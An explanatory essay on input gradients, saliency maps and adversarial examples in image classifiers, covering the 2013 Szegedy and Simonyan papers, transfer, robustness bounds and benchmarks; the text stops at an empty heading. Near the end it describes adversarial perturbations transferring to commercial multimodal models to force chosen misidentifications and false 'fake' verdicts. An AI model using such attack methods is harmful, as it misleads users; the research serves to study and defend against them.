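# Input Gradients and Adversarial Examples as Evidence About What Neural Networks Learn

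## Input gradients and three meanings of "relying on a feature"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network applies, so researchers have to work it out from how the network behaves. One simple way is to change a picture slightly and measure how the output changes. The *input gradient* collects these measurements for a whole picture, as the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each input value, at one particular input.

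Two papers from December 2013 used such derivatives to opposite effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used them to show that networks are unstable, while Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used them to explain a network's decisions. It seems odd that the same kind of quantity should expose a network's responses to things that ought not to matter and also serve as a guide to what matters. Much of the oddness comes from the phrase "the features the network relies on", which has at least three meanings. (A feature is any property of the input that a network could use to predict, from the brightness of one patch to the presence of a wheel.)

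### From pixels to a loss

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The network passes this list through layers of neurons, and the outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed "activation function" to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

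The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a *logit*. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. To turn them into probabilities, the *softmax* formula takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where S_c is the logit of class c. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. This looks like a technicality, but it matters for gradients: the derivative of a single logit includes whatever that logit has in common with all the others, and the common part has no bearing on the answer.

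Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the *loss*. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

### Differentiating with respect to the input

A training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures. It computes the derivatives by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and reuses at each layer the derivatives already found for the layer above. The same pass can also continue past the first layer to the input, giving the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel.

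Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed, but to study or attack a trained network, one fixes the weights and optimises over the input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* shows students how to get the gradient of one class's output with respect to an image with a single call in the software library PyTorch.

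Suppose a small network has two inputs, u and v, one hidden neuron h = ReLU(3u − v), and one output S = 2h. At u = 1, v = 1, 3u − v is 2, so the neuron is active and S = 4. The derivative of S with respect to each input is the product of the weights between them, which is 3 × 2 = 6 for u and −1 × 2 = −2 for v. At u = 1, v = 4, 3u − v is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero and both derivatives are zero. In a large network, each pixel reaches the output along many routes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative as a sum over all these routes. Each route adds the product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions. An inactive ReLU has slope zero, so any route through it contributes nothing. Different pictures activate different neurons, so the input gradient varies from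 picture to picture even though the weights stay the same.

One can differentiate either a logit or the loss, and the results differ. The *logit gradient* describes one class's raw score. The *loss gradient* combines all of them:

∇loss = Σ_k p_k ∇S_k − ∇S_y,

where y is the correct class and ∇ stands for the input gradient. It is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, minus the logit gradient of the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, the two terms nearly cancel, and the loss gradient can be tiny even where the logit is steep. Probabilities have a further drawback as an object of study. When Simonyan and colleagues searched for images typical of a class, they preferred the logit, because a class's probability can also rise through a fall in the scores of the other classes.

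### Small changes and their size

Call the change added to a picture a *perturbation*, r. It is a list of numbers as long as the picture itself. The gradient predicts its effect through the first-order approximation

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r,

where the dot means: multiply each input value's derivative by the change in that value, and add up the products. For a linear function the prediction is exact for every r. For a ReLU network it is exact over a limited region, since, as Petersen and Zech describe, the space of inputs divides into pieces on each of which the network is just a weighted sum plus a constant. In the two-input network above, one such border runs along v = 3u. Starting from u = 1, v = 1, an increase of 1 in v lowers the output from 4 to 2, exactly as the gradient predicts. For an increase of 3 the gradient predicts −2, but the true output is 0, because the change has crossed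 the border.

The size of a perturbation depends on the *norm* used to measure it. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For r = (3, −4), these are 7, 5 and 4. An l-infinity limit lets every pixel change by the full allowance at once, whereas an l1 limit applies to the total change across all pixels.

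The perturbation a function is most sensitive to depends on the choice of norm. For example, suppose a linear function has gradient (2, −1) and the perturbation's norm is limited to 0.1. Under l-infinity, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the output by 0.3. Under l1, the best perturbation changes only the first value and raises the output by 0.2. Under l2, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the output by about 0.22.

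### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a function of two values can show the problem with the common practice of treating the size of a derivative as importance. For example, Guerzhoy's teaching slides at the University of Toronto list among the key ideas that the gradient with respect to a variable "indicates how important the variable is".

The derivative measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. *Contribution* is how much the output changes when a stated alternative replaces an input value or region. The two can rank inputs differently. Let f = 2a − b, at a = 1 and b = 10, where f = −8. The gradient is (2, −1), so a small change in a moves the output twice as far as the same change in b, and a ranks first by sensitivity. If the stated alternative is zero, replacing a moves the output by 2, from −8 to −10, while replacing b moves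 it by 10, from −8 to 2, so b ranks first by contribution.

Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two kinds local and global attribution. In their example, capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Investing 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second yields 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first. An extra dollar, however, would add nearly ten times as much if put into the second. They give adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to make a network misclassify a picture, as a practical use of local attribution, and hold that an explanation usually calls for global attribution. Papers differ in what they mean by "saliency". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, uses it for a word's effect on the prediction and contrasts it with sensitivity, whereas the "saliency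 maps" of Simonyan and colleagues show the magnitude of the derivative, which is a measure of sensitivity.

A feature's contribution depends on the alternative value chosen for comparison. If b is replaced by 9 instead of 0, the output changes by only 1, and a again ranks above b. Zero is not inherently neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1 it means black, while for a program that first subtracts the average image it means an average pixel. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests what happens when all inputs shift by a constant and the network compensates, so that its outputs stay the same. The gradient does not change, but the product of gradient and input, a popular estimate of contribution, does. The same happens in the example if we write c for b − 10, so that the function becomes 2a − c − 10 with c = 0. The derivative is still −1, but multiplying it by the input now gives 0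 instead of −10.

For a linear function, multiplying the sensitivity to an input by the change in that input gives the input's contribution. Neural networks are nonlinear, so an input can contribute to the output even where the sensitivity is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, although the input has raised the output by 1 compared with a baseline of zero. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) found something similar with ten images of the handwritten digit 0. The gradients were close to zero for the images that the network classified most confidently.

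A region's contribution need not equal the sum of its pixels' contributions. If the output is the larger of two values that both equal 1, setting only one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. Ancona and colleagues saw this in practice when they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares. The resulting map depended on the size of the squares, and only the larger ones highlighted the main subject. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with a single score per pixel can satisfy both a local and a global notion of attribution, even in fairly weak forms.

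### Label information

Sensitivity and contribution are both properties of a function, so one could compute them even for an untrained network with random weights. Someone who asks which features a classifier relies on often also wants to know whether those features are related to the correct label. *Label information* is the information an input value or region provides about the correct label in the data, regardless of how any network uses it.

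An input can carry this information without the network using it. Suppose that two inputs are always equal and the correct output is their common value. Raskutti and colleagues consider a function that averages the two, with gradient (½, ½), and one that copies the second, with gradient (0, 1). Both are always correct, but the second function is not sensitive to the first input, even though that input alone determines the answer. The term "information" also needs qualifying, because each input is fully informative alone but adds nothing once the other is known.

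A feature can also provide no information about the label alone, yet add information to the rest of the input. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone provides any information about the label, but together they determine it. The information in a feature alone and the information it adds to the rest of the input are therefore separate quantities, and neither implies the other.

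Responding to a feature can also improve a network's predictions when the feature is uninformative alone. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a case with two measurements. The first is the signal that determines the label plus some disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights (1, −1) give a perfect classifier. This classifier is equally sensitive to both measurements, and setting the second to zero can make its prediction wrong, even though the second measurement alone is statistically unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and a model uses age to correct for the normal rise in blood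 pressure over a lifetime. Lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should count as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that testing features one at a time is too narrow, since it gives zero to features that are informative only in combination, as the coins are. The disagreement seems to be largely about what the explanation is for. Requiring dependence guards against a doctor seeing age highlighted and wrongly concluding that age predicts the disease. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if someone records the wrong age needs to know that the model's prediction will change.

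The derivatives in the two 2013 papers measure how sensitive a network's output is to its input, but both papers also made claims about the picture itself that do not follow from the derivatives alone. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, where one would look for information about the label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what object a picture shows, so a network whose answer flips must be responding to something irrelevant.

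## The 2013 search for small changes that alter a network's answer

If a tiny change to an image cannot turn one object into another, a network that has learned its task well should correctly label everything within some small distance of a training image. Szegedy and colleagues call this assumption a smoothness prior, and note that people arguing for deep networks took it for granted. Those arguments were about whether a network could generalise to distant inputs, such as the same object from a new viewpoint. Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption by looking for counterexamples, inputs that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. They named these inputs *adversarial examples*.

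### Setting up the search

Take a picture x of m pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label l. The task is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the l2 norm of the perturbation. The first condition demands the wrong label. The second demands a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The solution is the closest picture to x that the network labels l.

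This is hard to solve exactly, partly because a label either changes or stays the same, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the first condition with the loss, which does have a slope:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss here treats l as though it were the correct label, so it falls as the network's probability for l rises. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is very high, the cheapest option is to leave the picture alone. If c is close to zero, size costs almost nothing and the optimiser goes wherever l is most probable. A line search over c looks for the point in between at which the label just changes. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they want the smallest c that succeeds. This looks like a slip, since with c in front of the size term it is the largest successful c that gives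 the shortest perturbation.)

For each value of c, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its derivatives at the last few steps and can keep every variable within fixed limits. Its derivatives here are loss gradients, recomputed at each step. A saliency map uses one gradient, taken at the original picture, whereas the search follows many gradients along a path and then runs the network on the result to check that the label has changed.

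This procedure would find the shortest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped as a function of the picture. A network's loss is not convex, so the procedure can settle on a longer one. Every distance in the results is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest mistake. A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists, but the procedure can also miss one, so a failure would have proved very little.

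### Distances on three kinds of network

Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. They report the size of a perturbation as *distortion*, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. For AlexNet it averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich", and they stress that they picked the pictures at random.

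QuocNet, the largest of the networks, had about a billion adjustable parameters and had learned from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues trained a simple car detector on its last layer, then altered pictures of cars so that the detector no longer recognised them.

The most detailed results come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the average distortion that reduced each classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training, and an autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its input.

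| Classifier | Error on unaltered test images | Average distortion | Approximate l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Linear on top of autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

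The last column is calculated from the one before it. Distortion is the l2 length of a perturbation divided by the square root of the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a distortion of 0.058 is a length of about 1.6. An AlexNet input has 150,528 values, so a distortion of 0.0065 is a length of about 2.5. The two measures can therefore rank perturbations differently across datasets. The AlexNet perturbation is longer, even though its typical change to each value is about a ninth as large.

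Random changes do far less damage. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which is more than the distortion of the adversarial examples for most of these classifiers, it caused no errors on the training images for the two networks with hidden layers. With a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%. Noise of that strength has a length of about 28, some 17 times the 1.6 of the shortest adversarial perturbations. But its length is spread over 784 directions, so its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about 1. The full length of an adversarial perturbation lies along a direction that changes the network's answer.

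Three of the six classifiers in the table are linear. They apply the softmax directly to weighted sums of the pixels, with no hidden layer, so the gradient of each logit is the same for every picture. The linear classifier with the least weight decay needed a distortion of 0.062, hardly more than the 0.058 for the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, so depth alone cannot explain the vulnerability. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the required distortion, but the resulting classifier got a fifth of ordinary digits wrong. The linear results also make "discontinuous", the word Szegedy and colleagues use for what networks learn, a poor description, because a linear function has no jumps. They found functions that are steep in certain directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) later argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable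 because they are too linear.

### Transfer to other networks

Training a network again from different random weights produces a different network, so the exact perturbation that fools one might be specific to its training run. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by showing each classifier the adversarial examples they had made for the others. When one network misclassifies adversarial examples made for another, this is now called *transfer*.

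In the first experiment, the classifiers were trained on the same images but differed in design. Examples made for the network with layers of 200 neurons caused an error rate of 20.3% in the network with layers of 100, which otherwise made no mistakes on these images. Examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one. Examples made for the most heavily regularized linear classifier caused error rates of 47% and 48% in the same two networks, but those perturbations were more than twice as large, so the rates are not directly comparable.

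In the second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested networks trained on separate data. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and made adversarial examples from test images that none of the three had seen. The network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for one of the other networks, compared with 2.1% of unaltered test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size, so the effect was real but small. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. The other network trained on the first half misclassified 98% of the images with enlarged perturbations.

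Enlargement matters so much because the search looks for the nearest point beyond the first network's *decision boundary*, the surface in input space at which the answer changes, and a second network's boundary may lie slightly further out. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues later measured these gaps in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). In an adversarial direction, an MNIST network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, very close to the 2013 figure, and a second ordinary network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. Enlarging a distortion from 0.062 to 0.1 adds about 1.1 to its length, more than enough to cover such a gap. This fits the 98% for networks with shared training data, while the 43% suggests that boundaries lie further apart when the data differ.

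Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of different models are also close in ordinary directions, such as the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. So transfer does not seem to need an explanation specific to adversarial directions, because models that learn the same task tend to learn similar boundaries in general. But transfer is not inevitable, since they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both are vulnerable.

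Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, they cannot merely be quirks of one set of weights. Something in the data or the task must push separate networks towards the same sensitivities. We cannot tell from an error rate whether it is a usable feature of the images.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on a mix of the original data and adversarial examples, continually replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels. They measured error on unaltered digits and did not report whether the retrained network was harder to fool.

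### Bounding the sensitivity layer by layer

A search can show that a network is unstable, but showing that it is stable requires a bound that holds for every possible perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues proposed a bound that uses *Lipschitz constants*. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. It limits the slope everywhere, whereas an input gradient gives the slope at one picture.

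Computing it for a whole network is difficult, but a limit for each layer is easy to find. When two inputs pass through a layer, the bias adds the same amount to both and so leaves their difference alone. A ReLU can bring two values closer together but never push them apart, and the same holds for max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. That leaves the weights. The most that a matrix of weights can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, a number that standard software computes directly for a fully connected layer and that Szegedy and colleagues obtained for convolutional layers with a Fourier transform. If L_k is the limit for layer k of K layers, then

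‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖,

where φ(x) is the output of the last layer.

For AlexNet, the paper lists limits on how many times longer each layer can make a perturbation: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 793,000, leaving out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have a limit of their own. Taken at face value, this product would allow a perturbation to come out of the network almost 800,000 times longer than it went in.

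The number does not show that any perturbation actually does so. Suppose that one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and that the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the product of the limits is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so together they leave every vector unchanged. The product would be accurate only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU in between set any of that output to zero. Szegedy and colleagues state explicitly that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist.

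A small bound, by contrast, guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the answer. Suppose the correct logit leads the next one by 10. If the vector of logits moves by a distance d, the lead shrinks by at most 1.41d, so no perturbation shorter than 10/(1.41 × L) can change the answer, where L is the bound. With L = 1, that length is about 7. With L = 793,000, it is about 0.000009. The second guarantee is correct but too weak to be useful, because the perturbations that the search found for AlexNet have a length of about 2.5, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger.

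The guarantee depends as much on the lead as on the bound L. Dividing all the weights and biases in the last layer by 1,000 makes L a thousand times smaller without changing any answer, but it shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the guarantee stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues' statement that small bounds rule out adversarial examples therefore holds only if "small" means small relative to the lead.

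They suggested penalising the bounds during training. Provably stable networks have turned out to be less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist perturbations, lists a 2020 network that is provably robust on 32.24% of test images. It correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks reach about 95%. Prach and Lampert (2025), in *Intriguing properties of robust classification*, write that researchers still do not know how to train classifiers that are both highly accurate and guaranteed to be robust.

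### Are adversarial examples rare but everywhere?

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do well on new pictures but fail on slightly altered versions of almost all of them. They guessed that adversarial examples might have an extremely low probability, so they rarely appear in a test set, yet be dense, "much like the rational numbers". Between any two points on the number line there are infinitely many fractions, but a number drawn at random is almost certain not to be one. The researchers added that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

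The comparison with fractions does not hold literally, because each fraction is a single point with no length, while a typical network is a continuous function. If a wrong class has strictly the highest logit at one point, it also has the highest logit at every point close enough to it, so each such adversarial example sits inside a small ball of others. A looser version of the comparison could still hold, because many tiny balls can come close to every point while filling very little space. Experiments are needed to determine whether the wrong answers lie in tiny pockets or in large regions.

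Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit along the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches of that line. They also thought that isolated pockets would make transfer hard to explain, since separate networks would need to have pockets in the same places. For fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations per image, each of length 5, of which about 25 transferred to a second network. Random mixtures of the 44, with the same length, caused errors in the first network 99% of the time. For convolutional networks they found about 15 directions, and random mixtures succeeded 80% of the time. A length of 5 is three times what the 2013 search needed, so these experiments describe the space well beyond the boundary, but wrong answers there appear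 to fill a continuous region.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took on the other half of the guess, the rarity. They started from the errors that networks make on pictures with random noise. Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat, so that all the errors lie on its far side. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the nearest error is

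d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise of standard deviation 0.1 implies an error at a distance of about 0.23. In a picture with 3,072 values, that noise has a typical length of 5.54. The nearest error is then more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy picture, although 99 noisy pictures out of 100 get the right answer.

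Real boundaries are not flat, but for most of the test images that Ford and colleagues examined, the nearest error they could find was roughly as far away as this formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, random noise of length 31 produced the answer "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. A directed search found an error at a distance of 0.189, and the formula gives 0.246. On a flat slice through the space of images, the errors found by noise and by search were in the same connected region. Adversarial examples can therefore be the near edge of a large region of errors that random noise reaches only occasionally, so a separate population of rare pockets is not needed to explain them.

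The most recent evidence comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026). In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many directions the resulting images spread across. For an ordinary network with 3,072 input values, the number was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. They conclude that the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so any picture must be close to it.

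This seems to me stronger evidence for "dense" than against "rare".

Each search began from fresh noise, which already varies in every direction, so the count would be high even if each search had reached only a small region near its starting point. A simpler experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues bears more directly on volume. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to an ordinary MNIST network, which assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. Confident wrong answers are therefore common in the space of all possible images. Near a real picture, they are rare only in the sense that small random changes seldom produce them.

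### Single neurons and random directions

Before 2013, researchers had tried to interpret individual neurons, or *units*, by collecting the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and looking for what they share. For the 2013 paper's other finding, Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the units in a layer. On both MNIST and AlexNet, the pictures with the highest values for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the top pictures for a single unit. For example, the top pictures for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction" between units and random combinations, and that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole.

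Their evidence was a visual comparison of rows of pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted the concepts that individual units matched. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and checked whether the places where a unit responds most strongly overlap with the regions for one concept. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses.

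This contradicts the 2013 claim, at least for that layer and that list of concepts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since the pictures that score highest in a random direction can resemble one another without sharing anything a person has labeled. But if units were no better than random directions, the count should not have changed.

The rotation does not change the network's answers, because the next layer can reverse it exactly. It does not change the input gradient or adversarial examples either, since these depend only on the function from picture to output. Two networks can therefore have the same input gradients and adversarial examples even if only one has units that match nameable concepts.

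### Image and multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary image classifiers are still vulnerable to small changes. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for reference has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best networks on the list get their resistance from adversarial training, in which each step uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss. The top entry reaches 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, up from 44.04% for an entry from 2018. As in the 2013 search, failing to find a change that fools the network doesn't prove that none exists, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds. One entry's accuracy fell from 75.28% on the standard tests to 73.10% on stronger ones.

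Progress on larger photographs has been slower. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust ImageNet classifier is 78.80% accurate on unaltered images and 62.12% accurate under changes of up to 4/255. On unaltered images, 30 robust classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The newest model in this comparison dates from 2024.

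A network can resist small perturbations and still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Exactly one classifier matched each choice, so the two classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, and each agreed about half the time. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

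Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, have the same problem because of the networks that process their visual input. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that small perturbations reduce the performance of standard open models to nearly zero. Image encoders trained adversarially on a large scale helped considerably but did not remove the effect.

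Adversarial examples also work on commercial systems that the attacker cannot inspect. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations on publicly available image models and found that they transferred to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The researchers call visual robustness a "largely unsolved" problem. In a test with 90 altered photographs of public figures, four production models failed to name the person shown in 84% to 96% of cases, and gave the specific wrong name the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people in pictures. When shown eight altered photographs of well-documented historical events, GPT-5.4 called the event fake in 67.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 37.5%.

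## How derivatives are turned into explanations

Researchers were using input gradients to explain single decisions before 2013. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) observed that most tools ranked inputs by their importance for a whole dataset, which could not explain why a model gave a particular case its label. They defined an *explanation vector* as the input gradient of a class's probability at that case. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the corresponding input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

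### Molecules and digits

In their largest test, which concerned drug safety, Baehrens and colleagues predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures in the compound. They used 2,000 compounds to train a model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its inputs, then computed the gradient for 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and that five others counteract those ten. When all 142 were ranked by their average derivative, nine of the ten causes came near the top, and the five that counteract them had an average rank of 138. The tenth cause came 81st, apparently because very few compounds in the data contained it.

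The individual gradients also showed a difference between steroids and other molecules that the average hid. Epoxide groups make most molecules mutagenic, and most of the derivatives for these groups were positive, but in steroids the derivatives were just below zero. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

This is better evidence than a picture that looks right, because the chemistry was known independently. The inputs also helped, because they were counts of named substructures. A chemist can interpret the effect of adding one epoxide group much more easily than anyone can interpret the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter.

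The second test used 256-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier gave only a decision, with no probability to differentiate, so Baehrens and colleagues approximated it with a smooth function, a vote among the training digits weighted toward nearer ones. They differentiated this function and moved each image along the resulting vector. Many of the twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, and the researchers concluded that the vectors show how to edit a digit to change its class.

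Four years later, Szegedy and colleagues also used derivatives to edit digits until the class changed, but it changed long before the image had turned into another digit. The difference probably comes from which function was differentiated. The gradient of a weighted vote is a weighted sum of differences between the image and the training digits, so it has to be made of real strokes. A network's gradient has no such constraint. Imitating the classifier with a weighted vote also has a drawback, because two classifiers that give the same labels get exactly the same explanation, however differently they work inside.

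Baehrens and colleagues also noted that the gradient can be zero along a direction that determines the class, a weakness that later methods tried to fix. For example, suppose three clusters of points lie in a row and the middle one has its own class. The probability of that class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, even though position along the row determines the class. Second derivatives can still identify the important direction at the peak, but they are also zero where the probability is completely flat.

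### The saliency map, step by step

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Their argument starts from a linear model, in which the logit of a class is

S(I) = w·I + b,

where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant. In such a model, they write, the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

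S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The weights are now the logit gradient at this one image, and a single backward pass computes them. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map keeps only the largest magnitude:

M_ij = max_c |w_ijc|,

where i and j give the pixel's row and column and c the channel. M is the *saliency map*. For the maps in their paper they averaged ten of these, from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

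Even for a linear model, this map shows sensitivity and not contribution, because it leaves out the pixels' own values.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) questions the Taylor step. In a linear model, the weights that multiply the input are also the derivative of the output, but in other models the weights and the derivative can differ. For example, x² is an input x multiplied by a "weight" that also equals x. At x = 3, the weight is 3 but the derivative is 6, because the derivative includes the change in the weight. The two are equal in networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max-pooling, so this objection applies mainly to newer designs, such as those with attention.

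### Finding objects without boxes

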